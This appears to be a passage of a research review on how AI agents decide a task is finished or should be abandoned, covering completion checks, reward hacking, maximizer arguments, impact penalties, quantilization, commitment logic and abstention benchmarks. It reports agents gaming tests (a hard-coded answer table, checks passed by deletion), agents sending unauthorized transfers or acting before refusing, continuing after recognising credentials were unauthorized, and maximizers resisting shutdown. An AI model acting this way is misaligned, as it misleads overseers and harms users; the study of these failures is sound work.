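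This comparison favours ECT because the comparator decided every case with built-in shortcuts and never called a model, and because Liu chose faults that match ECT's own checks. A model that read the whole record was a stronger comparator. It accepted only 56 faulty records, but it rejected half of the sound ones. Another comparator, which had the correct answers, accepted 144 of the 288, so in about half the "unsafe" cases the answer was apparently right and only the support for it was defective.

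The second test is more informative because the agents could keep working after a rejection. Its main results cover 22 new tasks. Every system ran each task three times from a finished state and three times from an unfinished state that it could still complete.

| System | Stopped too early, of 66 unfinished starts | Completed with support, of 132 runs | Wrongly kept going, of 66 finished starts |
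|---|---|---|---|
| Existing check with its full controller | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Model that reads the whole record | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| ECT | 0 | 97 | 0 |

ECT avoided the early stops without completing noticeably fewer tasks, though the difference between 97 and 92 is too small to show that it completes more. On average, each ECT run took 0.9 more decision turns, 4,653 more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and 2.3 more seconds than a run with the controller, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. At that rate, separate certificates for all 40 invoices would use about 10 cents of the $20 budget.

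All the tasks were synthetic, the tools behaved predictably, and the agents used a single model setup. ECT also depends on complete requirements and accurate records, and it cannot check either. If the company forgets to require a match between invoice and order, the certificate will pass without one. If the adapter records a payment that never happened, the digests will protect the false record. Liu claims only that the recorded evidence supports the answer, not that the answer is true.

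### Passing the check without doing the job

When an agent can stop once a check passes, passing the check becomes its goal. If an invoice agent may stop once the accounts show no unpaid invoices, it can pass the check by paying the invoices or by deleting them.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far agents satisfy a visible check without meeting the full specification. It uses 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agent can see and run tests of single features. Hidden tests combine the same features, as real use would, and add no new requirements. The paper calculates the gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

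Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. In one case, the task was to write a C compiler, which turns programs written in the language C into a form a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program around the agent kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

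Such deliberate cheating was rare. More often, the agent built parts that worked separately but not together. On one database task, the code passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its handlers for separate commands shared no information. The researchers call both kinds of failure "reward hacking", although the second looks more like ordinary bad engineering. In both cases, the visible tests can pass when the task isn't finished.

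The gap tended to grow with the amount of code. For each tenfold increase in code, the level that only a tenth of runs exceeded rose by about 27 points, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search did not reliably close the gap, and more tests had mixed effects. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

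Asking agents to look for their own cheating did not work reliably either. In an earlier study that the paper reprints, the researchers had agents review their work whenever the visible score improved. The rate of hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on one benchmark but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on another.

Each retry gives a check another chance to pass a defective result, and one such error ends the task because the loop stops at the first result that passes. Suppose a check wrongly passes 5% of defective results, and an agent submits ten defective results whose chances of passing are independent. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

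A check may be faulty even if no agent tries to exploit it. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the checks in their own catalog of 69 ready-made agent loops and found 47 defects, most of which let bad work through. One check for a set of accounts required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty file meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting every transaction. The instructions forbade deletion, but the check did not test for it. The repaired check lists the original transactions and requires that all of them remain.

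A check is also weak if it gets its answer from the thing it is checking. For example, the invoice agent can write "paid" in its own payment log, so a better check looks up a value that the agent cannot control, such as the bank's record. Bhardwaj and colleagues also keep the checking program's code in files that the agent is not allowed to change.

After the repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged results. The researchers then stopped changing the checks and tried new kinds of damage, and the checks missed 23.3%. Catching every known fault was therefore weak evidence that the checks would catch unfamiliar ones.

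### When success is a matter of judgment

Some judgments can be turned into rules. In the catalog that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested, an objective counts as measurable if it has a number, a unit and a deadline, and prose counts as readable if its sentences average no more than 25 words. The first rule captures much of what people mean by "measurable", but the second is a rough test because short sentences can be unreadable too.

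A second model can apply looser criteria. Agents tend to overrate their own work, particularly on subjective tasks such as design, according to a report by InfoQ (2026) on Anthropic's methods. Anthropic therefore built a separate evaluator, after an engineer wrote criteria that let a model grade questions of taste. Zhang and colleagues asked human raters to compare pairs of results from visual tasks without telling them which had been checked. The raters preferred independently reviewed results to unchecked ones by a net 13 to 24 points, but preferred results that the agent had checked itself at the end by only 2.7.

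Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a model judge to a program's test cannot increase wrong acceptances if the work has to pass both, because the judge cannot let through anything that the program rejects. It can, however, increase wrong rejections. The proof concerns a fixed set of results. In a loop, a judge that rejects good work sends the agent back to change it, and a worse version might later pass both checks.

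The main argument for having a person accept the work is that written checks cover only what somebody thought to write down. A finance manager may notice that an invoice is for a canceled project, even if no rule mentions projects. When the aim is to satisfy a particular person, as in designing a web page, that person's acceptance is also part of completing the task.

Human review takes attention and causes delay. If the manager spends two minutes on each invoice, 40 invoices take 80 minutes, and if the manager is away on Friday, the agent misses its deadline. Larger jobs can become too big for a person to review, as Zhao and colleagues argue of agents that write more code than any developer can read. People also miss errors that their tests don't cover. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision, and the compiler passed a standard suite of more than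 900 test programs. SpecBench's hidden tests showed that the compiler also accepted many invalid programs, which the standard suite didn't include.

Selecting cases better can help human reviewers catch more errors. For the same amount of review, Advani's detectors found four to eight times as many false successes as the best model judge. A program could match routine payments against the bank's list and send the manager only the invoices with new bank details or unusual amounts. The manager would still need to check a few of the others at random, since a program that selects cases by known warning signs will miss problems that nobody has listed.

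## Why might a system with a finite goal keep going?

A system can finish its task and still have a reason to carry on, because no check makes success completely certain. This argument concerns a maximizer, an idealized agent that always takes the action with the best expected result. Giving a maximizer a finite goal does not limit how much it will do to make success more certain.

### The broom and the cauldron

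In *Task (AI goal)*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI safety and related subjects, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible in a bounded part of space, in a limited time and with limited effort. "Fill this cauldron before 1 p.m." looks like a task in this sense, but "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not one, since more effort always yields more paperclips. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, such goals are appealing because a system that handles only limited tasks needs less power and can ask its user questions along the way.

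In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Suppose the broom is a maximizer whose utility, the score it tries to raise, is 1 if the cauldron is full at 1 p.m. and 0 if it isn't. To compare actions, the broom multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. If the probability of a full cauldron is p, the expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the broom acts to make p as high as it can.

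But p never reaches 1. The cauldron may look full only because the broom's camera is faulty or its memory is wrong. It may also have a leak, as Soares (2017) adds in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. Suppose p is 0.99 and another bucket would raise it to 0.995. Expected utility would rise by 0.005, so if pouring carries no penalty, the broom pours. If every further bucket also halves the remaining doubt, the gains shrink but never reach zero, and the broom continues until it runs out of time or water.

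The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same argument about a machine that has met its quota. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of his book, a machine whose only goal is to make ten paperclips always does better by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping. It can recount them, then build better instruments for counting, and in the extreme case turn most of the resources within reach into counting equipment. Counting helps only because the machine could replace a missing paperclip, and the argument assumes that the machine has no better use for its time.

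Switching the broom off early would lower p, so the same arithmetic gives the broom a reason to prevent it. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky interprets the film's many extra brooms this way, as a means of keeping the water coming if anything happens to the first one.

### Putting a price on effort

A cost for each bucket changes the result. The table continues the example with a cost of 0.001.

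| Extra buckets | Probability that the cauldron is full | Gain from the latest bucket | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | | |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 0.99875 | 0.00125 | 0.00025 |
| 4 | 0.999375 | 0.000625 | −0.000375 |

The broom pours three more buckets and stops, because the penalty for pouring a fourth would be larger than the gain. If the penalty were 0.006 per bucket, it would pour none.

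This works only if the penalty covers everything that matters. In his talk, Yudkowsky imagines a person also subtracting points for other harms, perhaps 10 for a flooded workshop and 1,000 or more for a death. If each extra bucket has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a flood, the expected loss is 0.01 points, twice the gain from the first extra bucket, so a person who counted the flood would stop at once. The broom, which loses points only for buckets, pours three. If it could leave a hose running instead, it would lose no points and never stop.

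Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes the problem in general terms. When an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, optimizing it will often push the others to extreme values.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) prove a related result in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model divides the world into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of its scores for each region. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, so its score there never changes, and it can take resources from that region without permanently using up any of its own. A plan that includes taking them then scores at least as well as the same plan without it, and higher if the resources help somewhere else. For the broom, the neighbor's well could be such a region. Even if the agent places some value on the region, it may still take the resources if they are worth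 more to it than the damage. The model treats regions as independent, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede is not entirely realistic.

An invoice agent could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If its utility is 1 when every supplier has received the money, paying each supplier twice makes success more likely. A second payment to Hadley Paper would lose the company $1,200, but the $20 budget would not prevent it because the payment costs only a few cents in model fees.

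### Accepting a good-enough plan

An agent could satisfice, which means accepting any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold instead of searching for the best one. With a threshold of 0.95, the broom has no reason to pour again once expected utility is 0.99. Arbital tentatively counts this as a true task, because the agent no longer faces an endless series of plans that each take more work and rank higher than the last.

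The threshold sets a minimum for the result but doesn't limit the effort. Flooding the workshop also fills the cauldron with a probability above 0.95, so that plan is as acceptable as carrying one more bucket. The broom's choice between them depends on how it searches for plans. A search that starts with short, low-effort plans will probably find a modest one first, but then the safety comes from the order of the search rather than from the threshold.

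Parts of the system may also keep maximizing. Arbital and Soares both mention a subprocess that tries to use memory as efficiently as possible, which is an open-ended goal even if the system's main goal is finite.

A success threshold that is high enough for one part of a task can be too low when the task has many parts. If the invoice agent accepts a 95% chance of success on each invoice, and the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 40 right is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. To have a 95% chance of getting the whole batch right, it needs about a 99.9% chance on each invoice.

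### Choosing at random among good plans

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed quantilization, a method that makes extreme plans unlikely without having to identify them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, illustrates the danger of such plans with a maximizer that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a careful human worker, would choose each possible plan. It ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked plans that together make up a share q of the probability, and picks one of them at random. In the definition from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a plan above the cutoff gets its old probability divided by q, and a plan below it gets zero. Plans tied at the cutoff share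 the remaining probability in proportion to their old probabilities.

With q = 0.1, no plan can become more than ten times as likely as it was for the human worker. If one in 10,000 of the worker's plans would flood the workshop, the quantilizer floods it at most once in 1,000 attempts. A maximizer would flood it every time if a flooding plan had the highest score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples with a single rotten one. A random pick is probably safe, whereas a determined search for the "best" apple might lead to the rotten one.

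*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted distribution would come from. For invoices, the company could use records of how its clerks paid earlier ones, but no such records exist for a task that no person has done. The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step separately, because a factor of ten per step becomes 100 after two steps and a million after six. Drawing one complete plan at the start avoids this, but it requires a trusted distribution over complete plans, which is harder to get.

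*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that weaker optimization is unlikely to be worthwhile because it restricts all of an agent's planning, including the harmless part. It describes training that ignores results beyond a short time horizon as more promising.

### Charging for side effects

An impact penalty lowers the agent's utility by some measure of everything it has changed. The broom's score becomes 1 − impact if the cauldron is full and 0 − impact if it isn't. The designer no longer has to list floods, broken furniture and empty wells one by one. But someone has to define impact, and Yudkowsky's talk works through two attempts at a definition.

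One way to penalize an action's impact is to count how many things it disturbs in the agent's model of the world. This seems to work while the model is simple. But once the agent learns about gravity, it can calculate that every movement disturbs every particle. Moving a hand accelerates the moon by roughly 10⁻³⁰ meters per second squared. Every action then gets the same penalty, so the penalty no longer favors careful actions over careless ones.

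The other attempt compares the world after action a with the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing (∅). The penalty is the sum of the differences, Σᵢ |xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(∅)|, where each xᵢ is one measured feature of the world. The moon's tiny movement now adds almost nothing to the penalty, but the agent can also reduce the penalty in ways nobody wants. An agent that cures cancer could make sure the patients die anyway, to keep the death statistics the same, or trick people into believing it had done nothing. Chaotic systems are also a problem. If any action completely changes next year's weather, the agent incurs that part of the penalty whatever it does, so that part gives it no reason to avoid rearranging the atmosphere.

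A penalty for one known kind of harm is easier to define, and it can partly work on language-model agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favors for one team, possibly at the expense of another team that isn't present. Among the favors designed as traps, a penalty for harming the absent team cut the share that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of the favors instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of the teams that had asked for help fell by the same seven points. Telling the agents about the damage, in one version by identifying the code that had broken the tests, instead seemed to help them keep granting favors while choosing safer ways to do so.

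### Ending the goal at a fixed time

The deadline in the broom's goal solves part of the problem. After 1 p.m., nothing the broom does can change whether the cauldron was full at 1 p.m., so more pouring and checking have no value. An invoice agent whose goal covers only payments made by Friday would gain nothing by rechecking them on Saturday. A goal of paying "as soon as possible" has no such cutoff, because a payment found missing a month later would still be worth making.

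A broom whose goal is a full cauldron at 1 p.m. keeps pouring until then, because more water can still raise the chance that the cauldron will be full. The goal also gives no weight to anything that happens later. Arbital points out that it does not forbid the broom from destroying the world after 1 p.m. More ordinarily, the broom might open a tap to raise the chance of a full cauldron at the deadline and then leave it running, since it gains nothing by closing it.

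### The sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a time limit with physical isolation. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence or BoMAI, is a learning agent on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It works in episodes:

1. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator answers with text and a reward between 0 and 1.
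2. The agent chooses its text to maximize the total reward for the current episode only.
3. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero. A time limit ends the episode if nobody presses the button.
4. The operator can then leave the room and act on what the agent wrote.

By the time the agent's words can affect anything outside, it has already received all the reward it is trying to maximize. Outside money or influence therefore can't increase that reward, however capable the agent is. It may still try hard to get a higher reward, but only through what it can do inside the room.

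The agent must also learn that influencing the outside world won't increase its reward. Its rewards are stored in the computer's memory, and it might come to believe that its reward is whatever number is stored there, which someone could alter after the episode. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into altering the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's past experience fits this belief as well as the correct one.

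Cohen and colleagues try to exclude such theories by having the agent penalize models of the world for the memory they need to run during an episode. They assume that an accurate model needs more memory if it tracks how the outside world reacts during the episode than if it treats that world as frozen. Given this assumption, they prove that the agent eventually uses only harmless models, with a probability that approaches 1 as the penalty increases. They have only informal arguments about the period before that point.

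No computer could run the algorithm, which would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The agent also has a reason to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct, because the reward depends on what the operator can recognize. The sealed room also rules out most tasks that companies give agents. An invoice agent inside it could draw up a list of payments, but a person would have to take the list out of the room and make the payments.

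### Do language models behave like maximizers?

Agents built on language models don't explicitly run the calculation in the table. In the AutoLab runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the agents often quit early, whereas an agent maximizing the score would have kept going.

Training doesn't produce exact maximizers. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that approximation, limited data and imperfect optimization always leave a gap between what a trained model does and what its objective specifies. They still see a danger, because the objective never fully captures what the developers want. Optimizing hard for a slightly wrong objective can make the real results worse, and nobody can tell beforehand at what point that will happen. They conclude that developers need to limit how far they optimize general-purpose systems.

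Training could also lead a model to behave like a maximizer without doing a maximizer's calculations. If developers reward an agent only for completing tasks, training strengthens whatever actions led to completion, including harmful ones that the reward doesn't measure. Researchers have also found that some models interfere with attempts to stop them mid-task.

How dangerous this is may depend on how capable the agent is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Random changes would do little damage, since it takes skill even to get a code change accepted. The danger comes from an agent that is extremely good at raising a score based on outages and simulated tests. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, maximizing almost any fixed objective about outcomes leads to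 catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Writing an objective that avoids this would take an impractically large amount of information about what the designers want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The proof assumes an agent that finds the best plan for its score, and it is unclear how closely language models will come to resemble such an agent.

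*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models respect a bounded target. In one simulation, the model had to keep a level near a set value for 100 steps. Each unit it added earned one point, but a level 11 units too high brought a 110-point penalty, so overshooting lost far more than it gained. Across this and three related simulations, the models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then fell into patterns such as pushing a quantity far past its target. They had the rules and all earlier rewards in their context throughout.

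Overshooting lost points, so these models were not maximizing their score. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been imitating their own earlier moves. The test covered only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small, older models, with ten trials of each simulation per model. The test is weak evidence about current agents, but it shows that a model can run past a finite goal without being a maximizer.

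## When should a system give up a task, and do AI agents do so?

An agent needs separate rules for giving up, because a completion test doesn't help when the task is impossible or no longer wanted. For example, if Hadley Paper has closed its bank account, a program that checks for a confirmed payment will never find one and will keep sending the invoice agent back to work. Logicians wrote down the main rules for giving up around 1990, long before anyone could test whether language models follow them.

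### Persistent goals

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), define how committed an agent is by spelling out when it can drop a goal. Their central idea is the persistent goal. Take a condition p, such as "the supplier has its money", and write B(p) for "the agent believes p" and G(p) for "the agent has chosen to pursue p". The definition is then:

PG(p) = G(later p) ∧ B(¬p) ∧ before[B(p) ∨ B(□¬p), ¬G(later p)]

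"Later p" means that p is false now but will become true, □¬p means that p will never be true, and before[a, b] means that if b ever happens, a happens first. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". In words, the agent believes the supplier hasn't been paid, wants the supplier to be paid, and will keep wanting this until it believes that the supplier has been paid or never will be.

If the company cancels the order behind invoice 22 on Wednesday, an agent with this kind of commitment will still pay for goods that will never arrive. The supplier has not been paid and the bank would still accept a payment, so the agent has neither of the two permitted grounds for dropping the goal.

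A second version ties the goal to a reason, q. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a definition that looks like this in the same shorthand:

PG(p, q) = B(¬p) ∧ G(◇p) ∧ until[B(p) ∨ B(□¬p) ∨ B(¬q), G(◇p)]

The symbol ◇p means that p is true at some point, and until[a, b] means that b stays true until a becomes true. The new part, B(¬q), gives the agent a third reason to drop the goal, which is that it believes q is false. If q is "the company wants the goods on this invoice", the agent can drop the goal once it learns of the cancellation.

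In this logic, an agent's goals must be consistent with its beliefs, so it cannot keep a goal it believes is impossible. When the reason for a goal no longer holds, the agent may drop the goal but doesn't have to. A company that doesn't want its agent to pay for canceled orders therefore needs to add that as a rule.

All three exits also depend on the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. An agent that never opens the cancellation email will pay the invoice. An agent that mistypes an account number and gets the reply "no such account" may decide that payment is impossible and give up on an invoice it could have paid. *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* deals with this second mistake. Its agents adopt a goal when someone requests it and drop it if the requester cancels or if they come to believe it is impossible. They may take it up again if they discover that they were wrong to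 think it impossible.

An agent can also cause trouble for others by giving up without telling them. Levesque and colleagues describe two drivers, A and B, where A leads the way until B knows the road home. If A realizes he doesn't know where B lives, he has to abandon the goal of leading him there, but nothing in his own commitment stops him from speeding off and leaving B behind. They therefore define a joint commitment, in which a member who finds that the goal is impossible or already achieved takes on a new goal of telling the other. The invoice agent would make the same mistake as driver A if it skipped invoice 22 without telling the finance manager.

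Cohen and Levesque's theory has a well-known flaw: it can prove that an agent's goal will be achieved without requiring anyone to act. Suppose an agent has the goal of paying a supplier, is never wrong when it believes the supplier has the money, and never concludes that payment is impossible. The agent must eventually drop the goal, because the theory assumes that no agent holds a goal forever. But the definition of a persistent goal lets it do so only after it comes to believe that the supplier has the money, and that belief will be true. So the supplier gets paid, although no step of the argument requires anyone to send a payment. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, trace this objection to Munindar Singh and answer it by adding an assumption that agents don't put off acting forever. For a real agent, the doubtful assumption is Cohen and Levesque's,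 that every goal is eventually dropped. A program that never succeeds and never finds proof of failure can hold a goal indefinitely, and the definition gives it no grounds to stop, so the harness has to set a budget.

### Three degrees of commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat commitment as a policy a designer can choose. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) They define three policies, which the table applies to two of the invoice agent's problems.

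| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | Supplier's account closed for good | Order canceled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes that it has succeeded | Keeps trying | Pays |
| Single-minded | It believes that it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is possible | Gives up | Pays |
| Open-minded | It believes that it has succeeded, or no longer has success as a goal | Gives up | Gives up, if the cancellation changes its goals |

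The open-minded agent also gives up on the closed account, because in this system an agent can only have goals it believes it could achieve.

The blind agent stops only when it believes it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff also assume that every intention ends eventually, and from this they prove that a blind agent always comes to believe it has succeeded. This belief can be false, so an agent that reports a stuck task as complete is consistent with the theorem.

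Single-minded commitment is similar to Cohen and Levesque's first definition but differs from it when the agent is unsure whether it can achieve its goal. If the bank's systems fail on Friday morning, for example, the agent may not know whether they will recover by the evening. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, it must keep the goal because it does not believe that payment is impossible. Under Rao and Georgeff's, it may drop the goal because it no longer believes that payment is possible. Requiring evidence to give up seems the better rule for a payment with a few hours left, but requiring evidence to carry on may be better for a research task that could take months of computing.

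Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in agents that are open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such an agent, if it handled invoices, would drop an invoice when the manager no longer wanted it paid, but once it had decided to pay by bank transfer, it would not keep reconsidering whether to pay by check.

### How often to reconsider

An open-minded agent has to check whether its goals still stand, and checking costs money. Suppose each check of an order costs 10 cents, the average invoice is $1,200, and the company cancels one order in 1,000 between the agent's first look and its payment. If the company could not recover the money, checking again just before each payment would save $1.20 on average for each 10 cents spent. Forty such checks would use $4 of the $20 budget.

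A more cautious agent might recheck every outstanding order before each payment, which would take 40 + 39 + … + 1 = 820 checks and cost $82. Nearly all of the extra checks would be wasted, because the agent will recheck each order before paying for it. An agent that never rechecks saves the $4 but loses $48 on average over the 40 invoices.

The best policy ought to depend on how fast the world changes. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a testbed for this kind of question, with a simulated robot in a simulated environment that changes unpredictably. Researchers can adjust both the robot and the environment.

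In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran a series of experiments in a simplified Tileworld, where a robot moved around a grid and scored points by reaching holes that appeared and disappeared at random. They measured effectiveness as the share of available points the robot collected. They varied how quickly the holes came and went relative to the robot's speed, how long the robot took to plan, and how many steps it took before reconsidering. A "bold" robot finished its current plan before reconsidering, and a "cautious" one reconsidered after every step.

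The bold robots did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time on planning that rarely changed what they did. The cautious robots did better when the world changed quickly, because the bold ones kept walking towards holes that had disappeared. Kinny and Georgeff also tried robots that reconsidered when something relevant happened, such as the target hole disappearing or a nearer one appearing. These robots did better than ones that ignored such events, and this approach doesn't require choosing a fixed interval for reconsidering. The invoice agent could do the same if the ordering system notified it whenever someone canceled an order.

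The Tileworld robot had an easier job in one respect, because when it reconsidered, it could detect immediately whether its hole was still there. If the hole was gone, its program picked another. Agents built on language models often detect that something is wrong but carry on with the task anyway.

### Testing agents with paired tasks

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out the first task but not the second, which differs by a single detail in the instructions, the tools or the environment. The agent passes the second task if it explicitly refuses or asks a question without having taken the action at issue. A program checks the record of tool calls for that action, and a model judges what the agent wrote.

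An agent scores only when it gets both tasks in a pair right, so doing well requires noticing the detail that makes them different. An agent that always acts scores zero because it fails every task it should leave alone. An agent that always refuses also scores zero. An agent that ignores the task and acts at random with probability p passes a pair with probability p × (1 − p), which is never more than 25%.

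A trigger is a reason for the agent to hold back, and there are eight kinds. The table gives an invented example of each for the invoice agent, along with the average share of pairs the 17 models got right.

| Trigger | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| *Visible before the agent starts* | | |
| Missing parameter | "Pay the new supplier", with no name or account number | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Sort out the Hadley invoice", which could mean pay it or dispute it | 39% |
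| Conflicting constraints | "Pay everything today, and nothing before Friday" | 33% |
| High stakes | An order to transfer the company's entire balance | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | The agent can read the accounts but cannot send money | 67% |
| *Found during the work* | | |
| Tool failure | The service that verifies account numbers stops working | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The invoice is for $1,200 and the order for $1,020 | 28% |
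| Emergent risk | The agent learns that a payment would leave too little for wages | 55% |

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. The models were generally better at acting than at abstaining, passing 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those they should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap, with 91.7% for acting and 43.6% for abstaining.

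On average, triggers that turned up mid-task were no harder than the others, even though the agent was already carrying out a plan by then. The three mid-task triggers average 46% in the table and the other five 45%. The kind of problem mattered far more. Models usually noticed that a tool was missing or broken, which tends to produce an error message. They did much worse when two pieces of information conflicted but each looked fine by itself.

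In 74% of the failures on mid-task triggers, the agent had already received the relevant information from a tool and proceeded anyway. More frequent checks, which helped the cautious Tileworld robots, would therefore do little for these agents.

The agents were also no more careful when mistakes would have had consequences. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of cases where the task involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% where it only involved writing a report. People tend to slow down before an irreversible step, and a company might assume that its agent does too.

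### What agents do instead of stopping

Liu and colleagues sorted the runs on tasks that called for abstaining into four groups. In 59.9%, the agent held back and explained why. In 19.7%, it neither held back nor objected. In another 17.8%, it held back but never mentioned the problem. Holding back silently does no direct harm, but like driver A, the agent leaves the other party to find out alone. A finance manager who heard nothing about invoice 22 would not know that it needed attention.

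In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, the agent took the action and then told the user that it was refusing or needed more information. In the main example, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. In the researchers' opening account, the agent cancels the flight, finds no suitable alternative and reports that the rebooking failed, leaving the traveler without a flight. In their results, seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In either case, the agent could have used read-only lookups to find the problem before canceling.

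In other runs, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 sent $500 transfers without authorization after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million, and the payments failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough.

These figures have some weaknesses. Each model attempted each task only once. Language models wrote the tasks and environments, although three people who reviewed a sample of 100 pairs rated 94–98% of them as well designed. Some of the ambiguous cases are probably matters of taste, since an assistant that asked about every vague request would annoy users. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from before May 2026, so the scores do not cover later ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

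Newer models are not always better at abstaining. From one generation to the next, the Claude and Gemini models in the test gained 13 and 22 points, respectively, on the tasks that called for abstaining, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at abstaining. Within each model, success on one half of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other, with an average correlation of −0.10. A developer who measures only completed tasks would not notice if a model got worse at abstaining.

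### Recognizing a problem without acting on it

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, measured the gap between noticing and stopping more directly. They altered tasks from Terminal-Bench and the retail part of τ²-bench so that nobody could properly complete them. Some tasks lacked a prerequisite, and others had requirements that conflicted or left out something essential. A third group, called traps, looked normal until the agent had read a particular file or record, so the agent was right to begin them. In one example, a user asks the agent to recover eleven records when only five ever existed.

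Before any changes to the harness, the GPT-5.5 agent identified the real obstacle in 54 of 64 Terminal-Bench tasks (84.4%) but responded correctly in only 26 of the 64 (40.6%). A correct response meant formally abandoning the task, giving the right reason and not making up a result.

Part of this gap could be procedural. If an agent explains the obstacle clearly, failing to file the formal notice matters more for its score than for the user. The paper's main example from outside the laboratory is more worrying. OpenAI investigated a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and found that the activity continued after an agent acknowledged that using exposed credentials might be unauthorized. OpenAI also listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks as one of the contributing patterns.

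The researchers then tried to close the gap by changing the harness but not the model. An automated search proposed edits to the prompts, control flow and stopping behavior over eight rounds and kept the version with the highest score. When the score counted only correct responses to blocked tasks, the rate of such responses rose from 45.3% to 93.8% on the Terminal-Bench tasks used in the search.

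The results were much worse on new tasks. With the harness that a similar search had chosen for the retail tasks, the agent correctly handled 8 of 32 new blocked tasks, the same number as before the search. On 32 new tasks that the agent could complete, its successes fell from 19 to 9. A second search, whose score also counted completed tasks, produced a harness with which the agent correctly handled 10 of the blocked tasks and completed 19 of the others. The agent attempted each new task once, so the difference between 8 and 10 means little, but the drop from 19 to 9 is a strong argument for scoring both kinds of task, as Liu and colleagues do.

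In a further test, the harness itself wrote the notice of abandonment, based on the state of the environment, and did so correctly for 53 of the 64 blocked tasks. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues give the agent no credit for these, which is right if the aim is to measure the agent. Such a harness might satisfy a company that only wants impossible tasks to end, but somebody has to know beforehand which facts about the environment to look for.

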